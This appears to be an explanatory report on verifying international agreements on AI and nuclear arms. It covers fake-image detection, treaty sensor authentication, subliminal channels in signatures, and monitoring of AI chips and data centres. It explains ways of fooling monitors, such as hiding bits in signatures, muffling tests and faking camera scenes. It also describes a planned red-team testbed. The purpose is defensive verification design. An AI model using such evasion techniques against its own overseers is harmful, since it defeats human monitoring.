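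Compression, resizing and similar changes make fake images harder to detect. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a test using 42 image generators and put the images through chains of up to five such changes. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing would score 0.5. On the hardest set, after this processing, the best existing specialised detector scored 0.55, and the best detector they trained on their own data scored 0.75. One existing detector scored 0.97 on an older benchmark but 0.44 here.

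Gushchin and colleagues also tested general AI models that can answer questions about pictures. Processing made these models worse at telling real images from fake ones and more inclined to label images fake. That fits the Venezuelan minister's experience with Gemini and the boat strike video, although this test used other models and still images rather than video.

A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on its training data. *SSAFE* (2026) trained the same detector on four different collections and tested each version on recent smartphone and web photographs. One version caught every image from the generator GPT-Image-1 but also flagged 70% of the real photographs. Another, trained on only 10,000 carefully chosen images, caught 94% of the generated images and flagged fewer than 2% of the real ones. To judge a detector, a monitor therefore needs to know its false alarm rate as well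 as the share of fakes it catches.

Many detectors may perform poorly partly because their cut-off is in the wrong place. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) recalibrated a detector called Effort and raised its average accuracy from 91% to 97% across eight generators, most of them fairly old. Calibration takes little work, and a treaty body should do it. But moving the cut-off can't raise AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the images. Effort's AUC on the hardest processed images in the test by Gushchin and colleagues was 0.53, or 0.64 after retraining.

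These benchmarks consist largely of everyday pictures, so a treaty body would have to measure error rates on its own material, such as satellite images and photographs of server halls, compressed the way leaked files usually are. Video needs separate tests. Nvidia has built a synthetic-video detector for broadcasters and news agencies, according to a guide by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters.

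### Labelling laws in the EU and China

Both the European Union and China now require AI companies to mark synthetic media. The EU's requirements took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover companies that provide or use AI systems (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

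The EU AI Act's marking duty covers text, images, audio and video. It exempts tools that only assist with editing without substantially changing the input, and systems the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime. The EU is still developing common technical standards for marking and detection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users about suspected synthetic content. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility, but must keep a record for at least six months.

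These laws should make casual fakes easier to catch, because popular apps will often mark a user's output without the user realising it. They will do little about forgery by states. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and no intelligence service is likely to label a forgery. As more ordinary output carries marks, people may also start to assume that an unmarked file is genuine, which would help a forger who uses a generator that adds no marks.

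### When a third party sends a file

The earlier example, with a 10% suspicion of cheating and a 30% chance of fake evidence about any host, gives a rough idea of how much each check would help a treaty body.

| Rule for accepting an image | Fakes stopped | Genuine images rejected | Chance of cheating, given an accepted image | Cheating hosts with an accepted genuine image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
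| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Reject watermarked files, if a fifth of fakes have a watermark | 20% | about 0% | 23% | 60% |
| Use a detector that is right 76% of the time on real and fake images alike | 76% | 24% | 39% | 46% |
| Use a detector with few false alarms | 94% | 2% | 64% | 59% |
| Use a detector that flags most images | 100% | 70% | 77% | 18% |
| Accept only signed files, if 1% of genuine images and no fakes have a signature | 100% | 99% | 77% | 0.6% |

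The last two rules make an accepted image very trustworthy, but they reject most of the genuine evidence. The detector with few false alarms looks like the best compromise. But its figures come from the *SSAFE* test on GPT-Image-1, and a state faking evidence would choose a generator whose images the detector detects poorly.

A treaty body would therefore do better to use these tools to decide what to investigate first, and to keep files that fail their checks. When a file arrives, the body should preserve an untouched copy and publish the file's hash in a log that both sides can inspect, so that nobody can later accuse it of altering the evidence. It should ask the sender for the original from the device, since a copy from a messaging app has probably lost its manifest and some of the detail that detectors need. If the file is signed, the body also has to check whether the issuer has withdrawn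 the certificate, and why.

A watermark is a good reason to ask what AI changed and to look for an earlier copy. A detector's score should never be the only basis for an accusation, and a low score should not clear a file from an interested party. If the sender can safely return to the site, the body could supply a signing camera and ask for a new photograph of a detail it chooses, such as the serial numbers on one row of machines. It could then check those numbers against the manufacturer's sales records.

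## Treaty sensors that both host and monitor can believe

A sensor that stays on the host's soil for years is harder to trust than a camera that a treaty body lends to a visitor, who takes it home. The monitor expects the host to tamper with the readings, and the host suspects that the sensor transmits more than the readings. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. His sensors were meant to detect nuclear tests, but an AI agreement that put cameras or power meters in a rival's data centres would raise the same two fears.

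### A seismometer on a rival's soil

Distant seismometers can miss a small underground nuclear explosion, so the United States wanted its own instruments in boreholes inside the Soviet Union to verify a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. But Soviet technicians could intercept the readings before they left the country and replace them with recordings from a quiet day.

The obvious remedy is to encrypt the readings with a key that only the United States knows, but then the host can't tell whether the stream contains earthquake data or spy reports, as Adleman and Rivest (1978) explain in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*. Under one proposal, the Soviet Union would have recorded the encrypted stream and checked it at the end of each month, when it received that month's key. A month was apparently too long to wait, and handing over keys more often made them too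 hard to manage safely.

*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes the compromise that Simmons and two colleagues found in 1972. The instrument sends its readings unencrypted and adds a short code to each batch. To compute the code, it encrypts the first block of data with a secret key, mixes the result into the second block, encrypts that, and continues through the last block. The code therefore depends on every bit of the data. The host can read everything immediately, but to alter a reading without being detected it would need the matching code, which it can only guess without the key. A guess at a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

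The code still looks random to the host, and the monitor could have sent a secret message in its place. So the monitor later gives the host the key, and the host recomputes the codes to check that they match. To hide a message without being caught, the monitor would have to find a key that turns that day's readings into that message. This is as hard as forging a reading would be for the host, so both sides rely on the same mathematics. The equipment can change keys after every short batch, so the host waits for each key only slightly longer than a signal takes to travel to the monitor and back by satellite.

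Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described openly in 1976, removed the wait. The monitor gives the host a public key and puts the matching secret key inside the borehole package, which erases the key if anyone tampers with the package. The host can hold each message briefly, check that it contains only seismic readings and the date and serial number that guard against replays, and then release it.

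### Convincing other governments

Both designs left the monitor able to forge evidence, since it knew the secret key. Simmons pointed out that this doesn't matter if the monitor's only response to a violation is to leave the treaty, because the monitor knows it hasn't forged anything. When the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium on testing in 1961, the United States resumed atmospheric tests the next year and did not have to prove its case to anyone. But if a monitor took its case to the United Nations, the host could dismiss genuine readings as the monitor's forgeries. This is a stronger denial than "it could be AI", because the host can name a party that had the means and a motive to forge.

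Simmons's group considered a single key that the monitor, the host and a neutral party would build jointly, so that none of them knew the whole key. That would have required everyone to trust the same equipment, so they decided to chain separate devices instead. Each party builds its own box, with a secret key that only it knows, and the data pass through all the boxes in turn. Everyone has all the public keys and can therefore read the data and check the whole chain.

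A forger would need every party's secret key. The host can't discredit an embarrassing reading by publishing its own key and claiming that anyone could have used it, because the other boxes' codes would still be valid. Even if every other party, including the neutral one, conspires against the monitor, the monitor can still tell which readings are authentic because its own box is in the chain, though it might no longer be able to convince outsiders. An agreement between the United States and China could use the same arrangement, with a third box from a country that both accept.

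### Hidden messages in an authentication code

The host can check every message and still miss a leak. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example. Suppose the monitor's box holds two secret keys. They turn the same seismic reading into two different coded messages, and the host's public key decodes both to that reading. The box uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. Either way, the host sees a valid message with the right content, but the monitor knows both keys and can tell which one the box used. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

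Ordinary digital signatures can have the same weakness, because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, which allows many valid signatures for one message. A box can keep trying random numbers until part of the signature matches the bits it is hiding. Hiding ten bits this way takes about a thousand tries, according to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues. A modern processor could do this in about a second. If the receiver also knows the signing key, the box can put a much longer message directly into the random number.

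*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. In Klaus Schmeh's retelling on ScienceBlogs (2018), trucks would have moved missiles and dummies between silos so that the Soviet Union could not target the real ones. A sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile", with a code from a Soviet-built module, so that the Soviet Union could count the missiles. But ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so a module that hid ten bits in its codes could also have revealed where each missile was, which would have told the Soviet Union where to aim a first strike.

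The National Security Agency agreed that the leak was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The scheme was never used, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some of the history is doubtful. Simmons wrote one account about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and a reader of Schmeh's blog argued that the SALT II treaty did not limit Minuteman missiles in the way the story requires. The missile may have been the newer MX, which the Carter administration did plan to shuttle among thousands of shelters. Simmons published the mathematics of the leak, so that part is not in doubt.

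One defence is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the sensor can't hide information in its choice of signature. The treaty also has to fix when the sensor reports, because the sensor could otherwise send information by skipping or delaying a report.

A host has reason to worry about a sensor leaking keys, passwords or locations through its signatures, but not a whole AI model, which is too large. A sensor that signs one reading a second and hides ten bits in each signature could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under half a minute. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 25,000 years. Even at 200 hidden bits a second, it would take more than 1,200 years.

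### Signed data in the test-ban network

By 1989, a year after the superpowers had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, Sandia National Laboratories had built an unattended seismic station along these lines. The lab's *Sandia Technology* (1989) describes how the station attached a code to each second of data without encrypting the data. The equipment that computed the codes sat in the borehole beside the seismometers. It destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise it, and a radiation shield stopped anyone from probing it for them. It held enough keys to switch to new ones automatically for several years.

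The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its International Monitoring System is operating. The full system will have 321 stations around the world that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. Many countries check the data, and if they all used a shared secret key to do so, any of them could forge a reading. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia report, therefore recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations.

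A companion paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also recommended signing the commands sent *to* the stations. Without those signatures, an intruder could change a station's settings so that it signed authentic but useless readings. It recommended spreading control of the keys among several parties. It also warned that nobody had yet agreed which attacks the network should withstand, and that the data centre receiving all the readings was a potential single point of failure.

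Signing became a condition of certification for stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) showed that stations that measure radioactive particles could sign their emailed reports using an existing email standard. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues report in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations* that stations struggled to implement authentication, partly because the treaty's technical secretariat had not given them detailed specifications. Sandia tested equipment for American stations by trying to change the equipment's keys remotely, checking whether it detected intruders and reviewing the software. Some stations had to run for at least three months before the secretariat would certify them.

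Ordinary seismic equipment has much weaker protection. The Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021) reports that Michael Samios of the National Observatory of Athens and colleagues found unencrypted data, insecure protocols and poor user authentication in common internet-connected devices. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that an attacker with the password could alter the time recorded with the data. Analysts locate an explosion from the times at which its waves reach different stations. The fastest waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second over long distances, so a clock that is one second out shifts the apparent distance by about 8 kilometres. Readings from enough other stations would expose the error, but a treaty that relied on one or two sensors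 would lack those readings.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA uses cameras and seals to watch nuclear material between inspectors' visits. In the late 1980s, its standard camera system used 8-millimetre film and took a picture every 20 minutes for about three months. Sandia National Laboratories developed a video replacement that could store 26,000 pictures. The new system authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder, so a host could not splice other video into the cable unnoticed. The agency's newer digital cameras sign each image inside a sealed housing. Some consumer cameras now sign images too, but without the sealed housing.

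The interval between pictures has to suit the activity the monitor wants to catch. A picture every 20 minutes will catch anything that takes longer than 20 minutes, such as moving a heavy container of spent fuel. But a host that knows the schedule can always fit a five-minute job between two pictures. If the camera takes pictures at random moments, still averaging one every 20 minutes, it will catch a five-minute job about 22% of the time, so a host that has to do the job repeatedly will probably be caught.

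Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, a door or the camera. The agency has long used a seal made from a small metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface. Inspectors photograph the scratches before fitting the seal and check them against the photograph when they bring it back. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre and record each time somebody opens the loop. For spent fuel stored under water, Sandia made seals that inspectors read with ultrasound. Each seal reflects ultrasound in its own pattern, and removing the seal destroys that pattern.

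A seal doesn't stop anyone from breaking in, and none of this equipment helps if the host withholds the recordings. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency recordings from many of its cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later said it could no longer account fully for Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had not caught anyone forging an image, but no later inspection could fully close the gap in its knowledge.

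### Instruments that report only a yes or no

In the examples so far, the host has been willing to let the monitor read the data. But when inspectors want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, the measurements are secret because they could reveal the shape and composition of its parts. An information barrier is an enclosure around the instrument, with shielding and electronics that let out only an agreed result, such as a green light for "warhead" and a red one for "not a warhead".

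The barrier protects the host but makes the monitor's job harder. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, assumes that the host would supply and operate the instrument and would never let the monitor take away any part that had recorded secrets. A dishonest host could then supply an instrument that always shows green.

One remedy is random selection. Suppose the host presents ten supposedly identical instruments, and the monitor randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged five of the ten, there is a 28% chance that the monitor uses a rigged one and dismantles an unrigged one. If the monitor instead dismantles five, the host's best strategy is to rig only one, and its chance of success falls to 10%.

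These figures assume that nobody swaps the instruments after the monitor has chosen. Hauck and colleagues draw on research into stage magic to examine this danger. People often fail to notice a change in an object when they are distracted, and most overestimate how observant they are. A fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake could distract inspectors during a swap. A host can also influence the choice by putting one instrument within easy reach and telling the inspectors that they are short of time. Hauck and colleagues recommend sealing each chosen item immediately and setting clear rules for how inspectors and hosts may interact.

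A host that can release some of the data may want to review them first. The Red Box, a device that Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) developed for monitoring warheads, confirms that readings come from genuine sensors, signs them and sends them to the host. The host removes any secrets and forwards the remaining readings to the monitor, who can still check that they are authentic. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* reports that the device combines secret and public keys for this purpose. A treaty would still need rules on what the host may remove, because otherwise the host could remove evidence of a violation.

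### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to test whether an object matches a reference warhead without recording its secret design. A source sends neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each position. These counts would normally form a kind of X-ray picture, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with just enough counts to bring the total to an agreed number if the object is genuine.

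Take three detector positions and an agreed total of 1,000:

| Position | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Counts the host loads beforehand | Total for a genuine warhead | Neutrons through a fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| B | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The monitor sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 at every position, which the monitor already expected, so it learns nothing about the design. The fake gives 1,200 at position A. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, or 32 here, so a reading 200 too high is very unlikely to be chance. The host also has to make the loaded counts vary in the same random way. If it loaded exactly 700 each time, the variation in the totals would reveal how many neutrons had come through the warhead.

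The host might try to load 500 at position A to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors before it knows which object each set will measure. The monitor then assigns one set at random to the reference warhead and the other to the object under test. If the host has loaded one set to suit the real warhead and the other to suit the fake, the monitor will assign each set to the wrong object half the time, and both readings will be wrong. A host that cheats this way has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests.

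The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they have no electronics to rig. In 2016 members of the group and their colleagues demonstrated the method with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads.

The protocol shows only that two objects match. Two identical fakes would pass, so the reference object has to be genuine. One solution is for the monitor to pick the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country that armed those with fakes would weaken its own deterrent. Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models have a similar gap, because a proof about the model behind a published hash doesn't show that the company uses that model.

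### What happens in front of the sensor

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons wrote in 1988 that the problem now had a complete technical solution. But he assumed that the host could cheat only by manipulating the data. A host could also manipulate the scene that the sensor records, which doesn't require breaking any code.

The host can weaken the signal that reaches a seismometer by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In the best conditions, this reduces the signal by a factor of about 70, so a 5-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 70 tons. The borehole instrument would measure this weak signal correctly and sign it. Sandia National Laboratories concluded that detecting muffled or very small tests would require stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, so monitoring large countries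 would require stations on their territory. Even then, analysts would have to distinguish the tests from mining blasts and small earthquakes.

A camera is easier to fool, because the host could put a photograph of an idle server hall in front of the lens. The tamper-indicating enclosure would still show that nobody had opened the camera, and the signature would still be valid. The monitor could make this harder by sealing the camera to a fixed mount and installing a lamp in the room that flashes in a pattern the host can't predict. A second sensor of a different kind would help more. If the hall looks idle while a sealed meter on its power cable shows 20 megawatts, one of the two is wrong, and an inspector would know to check that hall and its sensors.

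Power meters have the same weakness. If the host runs a second cable into the hall, the meter's reading will be accurate but will cover only part of the electricity used there. Inspectors therefore have to check the wiring when they install the meter and seal every point where the host could later add a connection.

### Keys that have to last for decades

A treaty sensor may stay in place for 20 or 30 years, long enough for its cryptography to become breakable. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, one of the ciphers in Simmons's examples. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one of its keys in 56 hours. Around 1979 Sandia built a circuit board for seismic stations that used 256-bit keys for RSA, a common public-key system. A laptop can now break a key of that length in minutes. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper less than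 a week after Simmons presented the work.

RSA keys of 1,024 bits are the latest to look weak. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the secret key. In February 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, an 829-bit number set as a public challenge. Badly made keys are much easier to break, whatever their length. If two devices with poor random number generators pick a prime in common, an attacker can find it with a simple calculation on their public keys and break both. That would be a danger for a network with hundreds of identical stations. American standards have advised against new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys for more than a decade, but equipment in a borehole or a sealed cabinet is hard to update.

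A broken key endangers old evidence as well as new. If someone works out in 2040 the key that a sensor used in 2026, they can forge a reading with a 2026 date and a valid signature. The host could then claim that any genuine reading from that year was forged. The parties can prevent this by recording a hash of each day's readings that day in an append-only log, with a copy in each capital. A forger in 2040 could not backdate an entry in that log. If the hash function starts to look weak, the parties can rehash the whole archive with a stronger one before the old one is broken.

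Simmons's chained boxes also help because each party can choose its own algorithm and key length, so a discovery that breaks one box's signatures may leave the others intact. Large quantum computers would be a wider threat, since they could break both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that have replaced it in much modern equipment. In 2024 the US standards agency published signature standards meant to resist quantum attacks, and at least one box in a new sensor should use one of them.

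Changing a key is routine, and the test-ban stations can do it remotely, but a new algorithm usually requires new software or a new chip. That gives the monitor a chance to add a hidden channel and the host a chance to interfere with the sensor. A treaty should therefore set replacement dates in advance and let each side dismantle randomly chosen spares before the new equipment is installed.

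## Evidence about AI chips and data centres

An agreement to limit AI computing has to start with a count of the chips, as a nuclear agreement starts with a count of the uranium. Chips are easy to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but they are also easy to move. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a delivery van can carry several million dollars' worth.

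### Building an inventory

The monitor's bookkeeping would resemble that of nuclear inspectors:

chips expected now = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent elsewhere − chips destroyed

The monitor then compares the result with what inspectors find. For the first count, Scher and Thiergart suggest either monitoring the chip factories or having states report their chips and letting inspectors check the reports.

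Makers' sales records show how many chips a host has received. Several companies handle each chip, and each keeps its own records. Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes the processors, and firms such as SK Hynix of South Korea supply the memory. Suppose a maker declares a million chips in a year, each with eight stacks of memory, but its memory suppliers delivered 8.8 million stacks. The extra 800,000 stacks are enough for 100,000 more chips. The maker may have stored the extra memory or scrapped it as faulty, but the monitor now knows to ask about it.

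AI can produce thousands of convincing invoices, but a forger would also have to make them match the records of companies in other countries. This check is much weaker if one government has power over the whole supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures them there, so an American monitor would want its own people at the factory to count the chips as they leave.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a host declares 500,000 chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 2%. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips, chosen at random by serial number, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing. This works only if the host can't bring chips back in time, or move them from a hall that inspectors have finished with to one they haven't reached. Inspectors therefore have to seal the halls before they start checking, or visit them all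 at once.

Labels are easy to copy, and a rack of empty server cases can look much like a rack of full ones. Inspectors could read each sampled chip's electronic serial number and then run a calculation that only a working chip of that type could finish in the time allowed. After the count, seals on the racks and cameras at the doors would show whether anyone had moved the chips.

A host could divert working chips and report them as broken. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips in a cluster of 16,384, a rate of about 6 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, a host with 500,000 chips would have about 30,000 faults a year. Not every fault ruins a chip, but the host could plausibly report 10,000 diverted chips as scrapped. A treaty could close this loophole by requiring hosts to keep dead chips until inspectors have identified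 them and watched them being destroyed.

Smugglers may already have moved chips on this scale. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik. If all of that was servers, and each chip with its share of the server cost $40,000, the shipments would have contained about 60,000 chips.

### What 10,000 missing chips could do

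Suppose the books and the count differ by 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice. In 30 days they could perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is about half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

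Frontier training runs are now far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times as much. Companies publish little about their latest models, but training compute can be roughly estimated from the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 newer chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the same 40% of peak speed. The missing chips would need more than six years to match that.

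A gap of this size is therefore too small to hide a frontier training run from scratch, unless the host has several such gaps or a much more efficient training method. But the host could use the chips to improve or run a model it already has. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, a word or part of a word. Even at 10% utilization, 10,000 chips could produce 5 million tokens a second, enough to run 100,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. An agreement to slow down automated AI research would have to treat 10,000 missing chips as a serious problem.

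The gap is weaker evidence of cheating if compliant hosts often have one too. If 60% of cheating hosts and 5% of compliant ones had a gap this large, the likelihood ratio would be 12, and finding one would raise a monitor's estimated probability of cheating from 10% to 57%. If sloppy records gave 30% of compliant hosts such a gap, the probability would rise only to 18%. Rules for logging repairs and returns would therefore make cheating easier to detect by reducing such gaps among compliant hosts.

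### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A chip can also help to show where it is. The monitor's server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

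A one-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually well under 100 kilometres, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. Every tenth of a millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds 15 kilometres to the limit.

A host can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so it can make a nearby chip look distant but can't make a chip in Beijing look as if it is in Singapore. This holds only if the key has stayed inside the chip, since the delay strictly shows the location of the key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

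The method is also coarse. A 150-kilometre radius around a server in Singapore includes part of Malaysia and several Indonesian islands. The monitor needs a server near every place it wants to check. To confirm that chips are at a site deep inside China, the United States would need a server in China, with the same tamper protection as any other treaty sensor. Measurements from further away are often useless, because a 20-millisecond reply could come from a chip anywhere within 3,000 kilometres.

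A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or smuggled. Even if it replies, the monitor doesn't know who is using it, because a company in Shanghai, for example, can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. American regulators have started to treat remote access as a separate problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

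### Attestation and the chip's maker

Attestation is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about its identity or the software it runs. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the chip stores the hashes. The verifier, which is the monitor's checking program, then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the stored hashes, so the host can't reuse an old report.

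The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the maker's key, and compares the hashes with those of software that both sides have approved. If everything matches, a genuine chip started up with the approved software. The report covers only that chip and doesn't show what other chips in the data centre are running.

The maker's key is the root of trust: everything else in the report depends on it. A dishonest maker could certify a key that isn't in any chip, or supply low-level software that reports false hashes, and the monitor's checks would still pass. A government could order the maker to do either. Rival states would have the same problem with certificates for cameras.

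Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China already distrusts it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia said there were no backdoors.

If a treaty relied on one company's key, any doubt about that company would weaken trust in the treaty, even without evidence that anyone had tampered with a chip.

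The host could also tamper with the chips, since it keeps them in its own buildings for years. People with physical access to commercial secure hardware have repeatedly broken its security. Scher and Thiergart think existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest ways to rely less on trusting the chipmaker. Engineers could develop open designs for the security parts of a chip, which both sides would examine before chip companies adopted them. A monitor could also scan finished chips and compare their physical layout with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem and warn that insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced. The strongest forms of attestation are therefore years away for most of the chips a treaty would cover.

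### Network taps and power monitors

A separate device that the host and monitor have both inspected avoids some of these problems. It can be much simpler than an AI chip and can go into existing data centres.

A network tap sits on a cable and records what passes through it. It could hash each packet and keep the hashes as commitments, so that the host could not later replace the traffic with an innocent version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, an April 2026 paper on this idea, aims to cover everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips.

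*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes taps as the main way to capture evidence. The taps don't need to interpret the data, because randomly chosen parts of the committed records are examined later in an isolated room. Only small, simple components for hashing, comparing and releasing data are critical to security. Each side relies on components that it trusts itself, so the design doesn't need chips that both sides trust. This resembles Simmons's solution for seismometers, in which each party added its own box to the chain.

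A monitor can learn something from the volume of traffic without reading it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text, which takes very little data. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs, for example by giving 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else.

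If each of the 128 chips produces 500 tokens a second, at four bytes each, the group sends out about 256 kilobytes a second. If the outside connection were limited to that rate, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 90 days. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds or minutes. However, researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and customers who upload pictures or video would need a faster connection. The limit would therefore have to be a compromise, and it would have to be revised regularly.

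A tap misses any data that bypasses it. The host could run another cable or carry data out on a disk. Chips inside one server also exchange data over connections that a tap on the outside cable doesn't cover. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions of this method would need new hardware around the chips. A tap also handles some of the most valuable data in the building, so the host needs to be sure it won't leak any.

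Another type of device would sit next to the chip and inspect its activity more closely. In one proposal, FlexHEG, a secure processor and the AI chip share an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The secure processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

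Power monitors give a rough measure of how much work the chips have done. If a hall uses 14 megawatts for a month, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about 10,000 chips were busy. If the host's job records account for only 8,000, inspectors can ask about the other 2,000. Power readings check only the amount of work, because a host can disguise what kind of work the chips are doing.

A meter reading that is 10% off could hide 1,000 chips in a hall of 10,000. The same error across a country with a million chips could hide 100,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Random errors in different halls would mostly cancel out, but a host that discovered a consistent error could exploit it in every hall.

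### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is one of two companies trying to turn these ideas into working equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it describes a pilot it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps and recomputation, which repeats part of a declared computation. Amodo is also working on ways to hash network traffic, analyse power use and wipe a chip's memory.

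*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute to find out how verification can fail. The first version adds verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while the servers continue their normal work. It is meant to test claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model is loaded.

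A small board in each server starts before the rest of the machine, checks the low-level software and signs the power readings. Other equipment limits and measures network traffic without storing its contents. A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence with the host's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt links to the previous one, so nobody can remove one unnoticed. A host that wanted to hide a job would have to fake the power reading, the network record and the attestation consistently.

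The institute, not Lucid, has authority over the red team that will attack Lucid's system by trying to fake power readings, reroute traffic and tamper with the machines. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing how to publish the results, including failures. The targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10%, and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips or any network traffic above an approved level.

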